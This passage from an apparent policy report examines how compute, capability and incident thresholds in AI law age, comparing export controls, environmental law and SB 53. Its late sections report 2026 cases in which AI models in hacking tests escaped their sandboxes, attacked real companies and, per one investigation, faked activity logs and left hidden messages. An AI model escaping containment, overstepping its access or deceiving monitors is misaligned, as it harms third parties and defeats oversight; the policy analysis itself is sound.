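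The six-month wait before a new limit took effect was too long when computers were doubling in speed every year. An increase announced in February 2000 took effect on August 14, and the administration announced the next one on August 30. Congress cut the wait to 60 days that October. At that rate of doubling, a six-month wait makes a new limit about 29% too low on its first day (1 / 2^0.5 ≈ 0.71), and a 60-day wait makes it about 11% too low.

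The 1997 act also contained a drafting mistake that is easy to repeat. It required officials to inspect every exported computer above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery, and at first this threshold did not change when the president raised the threshold for notification. Congress linked the two in 1999. In January 2002 officials still had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers that were no longer advanced enough to control.

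### How the measure itself failed

Raising the limit could not make MTOPS a good measure. Stanford researchers had already concluded in 1995, in a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, that it was a poor basis for export control. In 1992 a high-performance computer was almost always a single machine. By the late 1990s, buyers could link ordinary computers that were each below the limit into a cluster far above it. A congressional committee reported in 1999 that buyers in China were doing so. This is the hardware version of case C, in which many small contributions add up to something that none of them would be alone.

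MTOPS also depended on processor clock rate and did not account for how fast a machine could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. Between December 2000 and April 2001, three reviews called for dropping the measure. Its defenders replied that an imperfect benchmark was better than none, and that everyone at least knew how to use this one. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favored ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but he kept them because the 1997 act required them. The act let him change the number, but it specified MTOPS as the measure.

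The replacement came eleven years after the Stanford study. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put into American regulations a formula that the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries, had agreed the previous December:

adjusted peak performance = sum over all processors of (weight × peak rate)

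The peak rate counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. It is multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which repeat one operation on a whole row of numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others. The limit of 0.75 "weighted teraflops" allowed 2.5 trillion operations a second on ordinary processors but only about 0.83 trillion on vector processors, which were typical of specially built supercomputers. McLoughlin and Fergusson thought the switch from MTOPS might need Congress's approval, since the 1997 act referred to that measure. The president reported the switch under the existing procedure and went ahead.

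Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed that report in *President’s Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) and found that officials could not document how they had arrived at 0.75. The president's report also did not mention that 28 of the 29 computers the Commerce Department had licensed for export under extensive conditions since 2002 would need no license under the new limit. The Defense Department answered that technology moved too fast for anyone to list every military use, and that many of the exported machines were becoming obsolete. GAO replied that a computer of little further use to the US government could still have military uses for another country.

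That exchange also matters for AI. Officials had mostly raised the limit to match what was already on sale. This is a sensible way to avoid pointless controls, but it doesn't establish whether the newly exempted machines are safe to sell. Officials continued the practice under the new measure. Wassenaar members agreed a higher limit in December 2009, and the Bureau of Industry and Security records that the president sent Congress the justification fourteen months later.

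### Today's limits on chips and the control on model weights

Export controls now concentrate on the chips used to train and run AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sets out two tests for the most tightly controlled chips. A chip qualifies if it has a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a "performance density" of at least 5.92.

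Total processing performance is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit. An 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision leaves the score unchanged. California's SB 53 counts training compute without adjusting for precision. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area, which catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine. The rules' drafters seem to have learned from the computer clusters of the 1990s.

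The Bureau has also changed the rules often. It introduced the chip controls in October 2022, revised their technical limits a year later, and amended them again in April, October and December 2024. The framework of January 2025 extended the license requirement for the most advanced chips to the whole world. It took effect two days before it was published, and the Bureau took comments afterwards. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set conditions for certain chip exports to China, including independent testing in the United States to verify a chip's performance.

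The framework also contained the first American export control on the weights of AI models. It applied to closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) trained with more than 10^26 operations, and exporters were to start complying in May 2025. That month, under a new president, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the framework. Pillsbury, a law firm, later warned that the Bureau had still not formally rescinded it, and that the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. The agency abandoned the threshold in practice with a press release, but companies remained unsure whether the law still applied to them.

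### The Clean Air Act and greenhouse gases

The Bureau could rewrite its chip limits because they are its own regulations. An agency has much less power to change a number set by statute, as the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014) shows.

The Clean Air Act requires a permit to build or modify a large source of air pollution, and usually another to operate it. For construction permits, Congress defined a large source as one that could emit 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", or 100 tons for certain types of plant. For operating permits, the threshold was 100 tons. These thresholds worked well for pollutants such as sulfur dioxide, because only sizeable industrial sites emit that much. But sources emit orders of magnitude more carbon dioxide, so an office block or a hotel with a large boiler can pass 100 tons a year.

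In 2007 the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. EPA concluded that once it regulated those emissions, the permit rules for buildings and factories would also apply to greenhouse gases. It then worked out the effect of applying the statute's limits to these gases.

| | Existing program | With greenhouse gases at 100 or 250 tons |
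|---|---|---|
| Applications for construction permits each year | About 800 | Nearly 82,000 |
| Yearly cost of administering them | $12 million | Over $1.5 billion |
| Sources that need an operating permit | Fewer than 15,000 | About 6.1 million |
| Yearly cost of administering them | $62 million | $21 billion |

The newly covered businesses would also have had to spend $147 billion on permits, and EPA expected construction projects to wait as long as ten years. EPA therefore raised the threshold in its "Tailoring Rule", under which greenhouse gases alone would trigger a permit only at 100,000 tons a year, up to a thousand times the statutory figure. EPA said it might lower this later, though not below 50,000 tons before 2016.

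The Court rejected both steps. Justice Scalia's opinion held that the Act had never required EPA to count greenhouse gases here. The agency had for decades read "any air pollutant" more narrowly than the words suggest, and it could have done so again. The reading it chose was unreasonable because it would have brought millions of small businesses into a program designed for a few thousand large ones. EPA could not fix this by changing the Act's numerical limits, because precise numbers are about as unambiguous as a statute gets. An agency short of resources "may change its own conduct, but it cannot change the law". Even a promise not to enforce the original limits would not have protected small businesses, because the Act lets private citizens sue, with penalties of up to $37,500 a day.

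In practice, EPA lost little. The Court allowed it to require greenhouse-gas controls at plants that already needed a permit because of other pollutants. Those plants produced about 83% of the greenhouse gases from American stationary sources, and the additional plants EPA had wanted to cover produced about 3%.

EPA lost even though it was trying to relax the rule for almost everyone affected, because it had no power to change the number. The court also found more flexibility in the vague words "any air pollutant" than in the exact figure beside them. A frontier AI law could have a similar problem. If a court decided that learning during use counts as training, nearly every popular model that learns this way would eventually pass 10^26 operations. A federal agency enforcing such a statute could argue about what "training" means, but it could not raise the threshold to 10^28.

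### New statutes and American rulemaking

The legally safest way to change a number in a statute is to pass another statute. A court can't find that the legislature lacked the authority, so opponents have fewer grounds to challenge the change. Legislatures can also move quickly when they agree, as New York's did when it replaced its definition of a frontier model in March 2026. But nothing requires them to agree, and a governor or president can veto the bill.

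The alternative is to let an agency set the number by regulation. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how this works at the federal level. The agency normally publishes a proposal, invites public comments, responds to them and publishes a final rule, which takes effect after another 30 to 60 days. The process takes from several months to several years. White House review typically adds several more months for rules with large economic effects. With compute efficiency rising sixfold a year, a number proposed at the start of a two-year process would be 36 times too high by the end.

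Agencies can move faster by skipping some or all of these steps for "good cause", and the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the usual 30-day wait for one of its chip rules in October 2023. Congress can also shorten the procedure in the statute or give the agency a deadline. But comments have some value, because outsiders may know things about training runs that the agency does not, and a rule that nobody could comment on will have fewer defenders when a new administration arrives.

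Lawsuits are the other risk, and three legal doctrines make them more likely to succeed. Until the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department defined these as motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The court upheld the definition because the statute was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable. Today a court would decide for itself which definition fits the statute better. *Loper Bright* changes little where Congress has expressly told an agency to define a term.

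Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give an agency lawmaking power without an "intelligible principle" to guide it. This test has been easy to pass, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground in only two cases, both in 1935. Some justices want a stricter test but have not prevailed so far. In June 2025, the Court rejected a nondelegation challenge to a federal telecommunications fund in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

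The major questions doctrine is probably the most serious obstacle to an agency updating an AI threshold. Under this doctrine, courts will not read a statute as giving an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly said so. The Supreme Court first used the name in 2022, but its 2014 greenhouse-gas decision had already relied on the idea. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical federal law that lets an agency "define, and thereafter update" the technical conditions for a frontier model. The agency uses a FLOP threshold for ten years, then switches to a capability test after someone invents a kind of AI that needs very little training compute. A sceptical court might hold that Congress had never clearly approved a licensing system based on such a different and less objective test.

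This would repeat the MTOPS problem, because power to change the number does not necessarily include power to change the measure, which is often what goes out of date. Congress could reduce this risk by expressly authorizing both kinds of change and listing what the agency must consider. But a very broad grant of power lets unelected officials decide which companies to regulate, and a Supreme Court that revived the nondelegation doctrine might strike it down.

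### The EU's delegated acts

Article 51(3) of the AI Act already requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds for systemic risk when necessary, and to add benchmarks and indicators, in light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The Commission does this through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under powers granted in a law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Either can block the act but not rewrite it. On paper, the Commission could change the 10^25 threshold within a year of starting work.

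The Commission has been slow to use its power to update the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although it expected to start enforcing the rules in August and tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months.

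Meanwhile, the EU's full legislature amended the AI Act itself through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, postponed the duties for high-risk systems and added new bans. A month later, the Center for Data Innovation still gave the Article 51 threshold as 10^25. The legislature had therefore passed a large package of amendments before the supposedly quicker procedure was used to change the threshold.

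A likely reason is that a faster procedure does not settle whether the threshold should go up, as France and Germany wanted, or down, to keep pace with better algorithms. The Commission can add benchmarks as well as change the threshold, so it could respond to both concerns. But it would first have to decide what the threshold is for, and the companies that lost out would object.

### California's review and the SB 1047 handover

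California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still fit the technology. The department then sends recommendations to the legislature, which has to pass a new law to adopt them. This process carries almost no legal risk, because no agency changes the definitions. It also guarantees an annual review of the threshold, which most statutes don't. But a recommendation has no effect on a developer whose leading model falls below 10^26 before the legislature acts, as in case A.

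The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further. Its final version used the 10^26 figure until January 1, 2027, and then gave the choice of number to the state's Government Operations Agency. If the agency had not issued a regulation by that date, the old definition would have stayed in force until it did. This default prevents a gap in which the old definition has expired, its replacement isn't ready, and nobody has any duties. But it also lets an agency under pressure from both sides keep the old number by doing nothing. A deadline that outsiders could enforce in court would have made that harder.

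A more serious flaw was that the clause let the agency adjust only one of the bill's two thresholds. SB 1047 covered a model only if its training compute had also cost more than $100 million at market prices, and the agency could not change that figure. In 2024 the cost condition made no difference, because any training run of 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million. But if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 to keep up with better algorithms, a run of that size might well have cost less than $100 million, and the model would have stayed outside the law. Falling prices for computation would have made this problem worse every year. The 1997 act on computer exports had at first done much the same with its figures for notification and inspection, fixing one and leaving the other adjustable.

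### Indexing and the Montreal Protocol

A legislature can avoid later decisions about a threshold by tying it to a published index. American companies, for example, must notify the government before large mergers. Congress set the basic threshold at $50 million in 2000 and told officials to adjust it each year in line with the size of the economy. By 2025 it had risen to $126.4 million without Congress needing to vote on it again.

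An indexed compute threshold would fall each year as compute efficiency improved. The calculation is simple, but no official body publishes the efficiency index it requires. The two estimates from the previous section, a sixfold improvement a year and a doubling every nine months, would produce thresholds that differ more than tenfold after three years. Merger officials can use national accounts, which statisticians compile for many other purposes, but an AI efficiency index would depend on a few researchers' choices of tests and models, and every developer near the threshold would have a reason to dispute those choices. Indexing also keeps the original measure, so it would have held the MTOPS threshold at the right level while clusters made MTOPS useless as a measure.

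The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has separate procedures for these two kinds of change. Under Article 2(9), the parties can adjust the timetable for phasing out a chemical that the treaty already lists. A proposed adjustment requires six months' notice. The parties try to reach consensus, but if they can't, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. Six months after the official notification, the adjustment binds every party without ratification, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

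An adjustment can take effect much faster than an amendment. In September 2007 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adjusted the timetable for HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, and the change was in force by the following May. In October 2016 they agreed to the Kigali Amendment, which added another group, HFCs. It entered into force in January 2019, and the US Senate did not approve it until September 2022.

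Manufacturers had adopted HFCs largely because the treaty restricted the older chemicals. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Regulated industries often move to substitutes that the original list does not cover. AI developers may do something similar if they get more of a model's ability from computation at the time of use, which no training threshold counts. The ozone treaty could use a slow procedure for new chemicals because they appear only every few decades. AI developers change their methods much more often, so a law that made only the threshold number easy to change would probably go out of date.

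| Method | Who decides | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | Legislature, subject to veto | Months to many years | May never happen |
| US federal regulation | Agency | Several months to several years | Lawsuits, above all over a new measure |
| EU delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | Up to six months for objections, after preparation | The Commission may not act |
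| California's annual review | Department advises, legislature decides | Yearly advice, then a new statute | Advice binds nobody |
| SB 1047's handover | State agency, with the old number as default | As fast as the agency chooses | The cost condition could not move |
| Indexing | A formula | Automatic, usually yearly | No accepted index of compute efficiency |
| Montreal adjustment | Treaty members, by two-thirds vote if necessary | About a year | Cannot add a new chemical |

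### Definitions that move by themselves

Some definitions do not need an update because they refer to something that changes. Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* covers general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. If a common scale of capability exists, that second definition can be written as a formula. Let c be a model's score and B(t) the best score that any model had reached by time t. The model counts as frontier at time t if

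c ≥ B(t − 1 year)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best score rises steadily from 100 in January 2025 to 120 in January 2026 and 140 in January 2027. A model that scores 125 is among the best in the world when it comes out in April 2026. It leaves the category a year later, even though nobody has changed the model. This keeps the category from filling up with ordinary models, as it would with a fixed threshold. But if a score of 110 is enough to help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, the model is as dangerous when it leaves the category as when it came out. GAO made the same objection about old computers in 2006.

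The definition also gives odd results if progress stops. If the best score stays at 140 throughout 2027, by January 2028 only models that score 140 are within a year of the best, and a model that scores 139 is exempt. When progress is fast, the category includes models far weaker than the leaders.

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 model *of 2024*. As algorithms improved, the number of operations needed to meet the second test would have fallen automatically, so the law would have covered efficient models such as the one in case A. But because the performance standard stayed at its 2024 level, the law would also have covered more ordinary models every year. Legislators later replaced this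 test with the $100 million cost condition, which excluded models that were cheap to train.

The better reference point depends on what the legislature fears. A fixed level of capability suits a danger that people already understand, such as help with making a biological weapon, because that danger does not shrink when a better model appears. A moving one suits the fear that the newest models will have abilities nobody has seen before. The Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals, takes the second approach. It treats a chemical as "new" until EPA adds it to a list. A model could similarly stop counting as "frontier" once regulators knew it well enough, though someone would have to decide when that was.

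The abandoned control on model weights used another reference point, the most advanced open-weight model. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it exempted any closed model less powerful than that one, even if its training had used more than 10^26 operations. Stopping a company from exporting something worse than what anyone can download makes little sense. The MTOPS limits were also adjusted for foreign availability, but the president had to write a report each time. The exemption for model weights would have widened as soon as anyone, including a Chinese company, released a better open-weight model.

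### Who measures the best model

All of these definitions require someone to judge which model is best, or at least how good a given model is. The ranking depends on the choice of tests, since one model may lead in programming and another in biology. The best model may also be one that its developer uses only internally. Article 3(64) refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models, which suggests that a secret model would not change the threshold until someone had tested it and reported the results.

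Officials had this problem when they set the export limit in 2006. They judged what computers were available around the world partly from the Top500, a list of supercomputers that two universities maintained. GAO pointed out that the entries came from a questionnaire, that the government had not verified them, and that the list's producers admitted it might contain errors. And a computer's speed is much easier to measure than an AI model's ability to help with a cyberattack. If a company's legal duties depended on its place in a ranking of AI models, it would also have a reason to do badly on the tests or withhold a strong result.

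The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities in consultation with industry and update it regularly. A public body would be harder for one company to influence than a private list, and it could publish a reference score at fixed intervals, such as every six months, so that developers knew what they had to meet. After *Loper Bright*, Congress would be wise to state expressly that the published score has legal force.

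Even then, a developer would often learn too late whether the law covered it, because that would depend on its model's test results and on how good its rivals' models were on the day of release. The problem is worst for the unknown company in case B, which may have no contact with regulators and no experience with the official tests. The EU reduces this problem by combining a relative definition with a fixed presumption at 10^25 FLOP, which gives most developers a number they can check for themselves. But the Commission has to find and measure a capable model below that number before the definition has any effect.

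## Triggers based on tests of a model and on incidents

A law can also base duties on what a model can do. *Legal Considerations* gives the main argument for such a capability trigger. Training compute is a stand-in for capability, and capability is a stand-in for risk, so a compute threshold can misjudge risk if either stand-in is inaccurate. Testing the model directly removes the first source of error. If a company finds a way to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, the model may fall below a compute threshold, but its test result should stay the same. A capability trigger can also leave out a model that used a huge amount of compute but turned out mediocre.

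A developer can calculate a model's training compute with a formula, but drafters need a test to measure its ability to help with a cyberattack. The result depends on many decisions about how to run the test.

### From a danger to a pass mark

To turn a test into a legal condition, somebody has to choose a danger, a task that represents it, a score that counts as dangerous, a tester, a date and a consequence. The safety framework that Anthropic published to comply with SB 53 covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and sabotage by models or loss of control over them. It sorts models into tiers by their capabilities in these areas.

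The table uses cyberattacks as its example. Details of the testing come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), but the pass mark and the exact consequence are invented.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Danger | The model can carry out a cyberattack |
| Task | "Capture the flag": break into a machine on a test network and retrieve a hidden piece of information |
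| Pass mark | 30 of 40 challenges |
| Tester | The company, with outside partners who build some of the test networks |
| Date | Before release |
| Consequence | The company may release the model only with extra safeguards against hacking |

A high score is the bad result here, because it means the model can do the dangerous thing.

The task is probably the hardest thing to choose. Capture-the-flag challenges resemble real attacks, but a real network has staff who may notice an intruder, and a model that does badly at the challenges might still write excellent fraudulent emails. Tests also become outdated. Anthropic began in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges and has since added harder tests that require a model to find previously unknown vulnerabilities. A statute that named the 2025 test could end up like the export law that named MTOPS, because once most leading models solve nearly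 all 40 challenges, the score no longer separates a fairly capable model from a very dangerous one.

### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

California lets companies choose their own tests and pass marks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the precautions it bases on the results. The developer must then comply with its framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

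Suppose a company promises in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that solves at least 30 of the 40 challenges. Without SB 53, a company that broke this promise would mainly risk embarrassment. Under SB 53, the promise works as a legal trigger, so if a model solved 32 challenges and the company released it without the safeguards, the company would be violating the law. If the company had set the threshold at 38, the same release would be lawful.

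The company can also change the number without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The text seems to allow a company to raise its threshold, release a model the next day and justify the change nearly a month later. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines, according to a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, cited in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

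Companies also have some choice about which promises become enforceable. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that can go further than the law. Breaking a promise in the voluntary policy would probably not violate the duty to follow the framework, but a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk could still be illegal. This may be a reasonable compromise, because companies would make fewer ambitious promises if they risked a penalty for breaking any of them.

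A vague framework is hard to violate. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Outside auditors could check whether companies do what they wrote. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an analysis for California legislators, an earlier version of the bill would have required such audits every year from 2030. The enacted law doesn't require them. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. These audits can catch a company that ignored a score of 32, but they can't correct a pass mark that was set too high.

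Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the general approach as "trust but verify". Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check. This is a good way to learn which tests are useful, but it is a weak trigger because the company that would bear the duty also decides when the duty starts.

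### The EU's capability test

The EU's AI Act puts the capability condition in the law itself. A general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches the most advanced models. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can qualify if it is assessed as having these capabilities using suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. But the Act doesn't specify a benchmark or a passing score, so a provider can't look up whether its model qualifies.

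The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It has to take account of seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
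- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Of the criteria in Annex XIII, only the benchmarks and evaluations directly measure how well a model performs. Parameters, data and compute describe what went into it, and user numbers describe how far any harm could spread. Because the Annex does not assign weights to the criteria, the Commission can act on a small model with an alarming result in biology, but the model's developer would have trouble predicting that decision from the list. In Kaplow's terms, Annex XIII is a standard, and its flexibility means companies will pay for legal advice on how it applies to them.

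### How testers affect the score

A model's score depends partly on how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities. Developers normally add filters that stop a model from helping with attacks, so a test with the filters on measures the filters as much as the model. OpenAI and Anthropic switched off such safeguards for their hacking tests. The score also depends on how long the model is allowed to work. The runs in which Claude models broke into real systems took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to a later assessment by Anthropic. A tester who stopped each run after an hour would probably have seen much less.

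A company that wants its model to score low on a test of dangerous abilities can give it little time, basic instructions and few tools, then truthfully report that it failed. To prevent this, a legal test has to specify the minimum effort that testers must make. President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with part of the problem, because its general definition included dangerous abilities that a model "could be easily modified to exhibit" and covered a model even if users received it with safeguards. Lawyers could still have argued about what "easily" meant.

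Tools that users add later can make an old result misleading. A model might fail a hacking test on its own and pass with a program that scans networks for weak points. The score measures the model with the tools it had on the day of the test. Annex XIII takes account of tools, but a developer can't test every combination that outsiders will try, especially with an open-weight model.

The number of tries can make an even bigger difference. If a model has a chance p of completing a task on each independent try, then over k tries

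chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time = p^k

If a model has a 10% chance of succeeding on each try, then over 20 tries it has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once and almost no chance of succeeding every time. Measuring the chance of at least one success suits most dangerous capabilities, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one. For a task people depend on, such as reading X-rays, the chance of succeeding every time is the more suitable measure.

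The scoring rule alone can decide whether a model passes a test. Suppose a test has a pass mark of 90%, and a model has a 95% chance of getting each question right on any one try. If each question is scored on a single try, the model averages 95% and passes. If a question counts only when the model gets it right on all four of four tries, the average drops to about 81% (0.95^4 ≈ 0.81) and the model fails. A statute that set a pass mark without a scoring rule would leave the tester to choose one.

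Repeated runs also matter in tests of how a model behaves. One of Anthropic's research models broke into a company's systems during an exercise and stopped when it realised that they were real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually carried on attacking. In simulations based on several of the 2026 incidents, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time. A regulator who required one clean run would pass a model with that rate about 70% of the time, while one who required ten clean runs in a row would pass it only about 3% of the time (0.7^10 ≈ 0.03).

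A model may also behave differently in a test than it does in ordinary use.

### Testing comes after training

A capability evaluation needs a model to test, so it can't trigger a duty before training begins. But developers can test a model before it is finished. Anthropic was running hacking tests on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. A law could require such tests at intervals during training, although it would need another trigger to determine when the developer must start them.

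Once a model works, its developer can use it internally before anyone outside sees it. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company deploys a frontier model, but it defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, so internal use alone does not trigger the report. A large developer's framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In New York, the state has to agree to the schedule. Either way, the state may not hear about a powerful model until the company's staff have relied on it for weeks.

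Testing a model can itself be dangerous, because testers remove its safeguards to measure what it can do, often before anyone knows how capable it is. In 2026 this led to break-ins at real companies, so a duty to take precautions only after the results came in would have started too late.

### What counts as a reportable incident

Test designers have to decide in advance which abilities to look for. An incident can reveal a danger nobody thought to test for, which makes incidents an attractive trigger when the warning signs are unknown. But the law still has to define an incident, and a narrow definition again limits the trigger to dangers that someone foresaw.

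SB 53 lists four types of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
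4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.

The first three types all require harm to have happened already, so only deception can count as an early warning. Late amendments limited some types to incidents that actually result in harm, according to *SB 53* (2025), a later analysis by the same committee. New York's original bill was broader. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that it could have counted events that had not yet led to harm. The version of the RAISE Act that replaced it in 2026 uses California's four types.

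| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours |
| Urgent deadline | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | As in California | 24 hours for some incidents |
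| Normal reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |

The New York details come from the codified text, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), and the Illinois deadlines come from a summary by the Illinois Senate Democrats. New York's "reasonable belief" test stops a company from delaying its report until an internal investigation ends, but it does not make less serious events reportable. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, finds that Illinois's definitions closely follow those of the other two states, so the three laws would probably treat most incidents alike.

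### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had confined them to an isolated network whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software libraries. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, and identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as a possible source of the answers to their test. They then broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the attack before OpenAI had linked the attack to its test.

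Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three more incidents, followed by a fourth in August. A testing partner's network had internet access by mistake, although the models had been told in their instructions that it didn't. In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. Meta disclosed a similar case.

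None of these events led to a mandatory report in California. At an August 10 hearing, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The table applies the four types to the published facts.

| Type in SB 53 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
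| Interference with model weights that causes death or injury | None reported | None reported |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Far below the required scale | Far below the required scale |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury | No reported injury |
| Deceiving the developer, with materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | Anthropic found no attempt at concealment |

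The exclusion for safety evaluations, which KQED blamed for part of the gap, is narrower than KQED suggested. It applies only to the deception type of incident, and only if testers designed the evaluation to elicit that deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. According to Mission Local, an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like a deceptive technique against a developer's monitoring, so the state could have argued that the incident was reportable, though it would also have had to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The investigators' report came out in late August, after the hearing.

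The duty also covers only frontier models. According to Kaplan's disclosure of December 2026, Anthropic trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. The duty may therefore not have covered some of the models in Anthropic's four incidents, however much damage they did.

Voluntary disclosure filled some of the gap, but the companies set its limits. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but it let the outside investigators examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

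### A lower bar for incidents

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the law's limits, telling Mission Local that it was not meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. Too many trivial reports could bury the important ones. Anthropic's search gives some idea of how many reports a broader trigger would produce. The company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and looked more closely at the 9.2 million that showed signs such as public internet addresses. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Requiring companies to report every sign of internet access would be useless, but this search would have produced only four reports if they had to report every unauthorized entry into an outside system.

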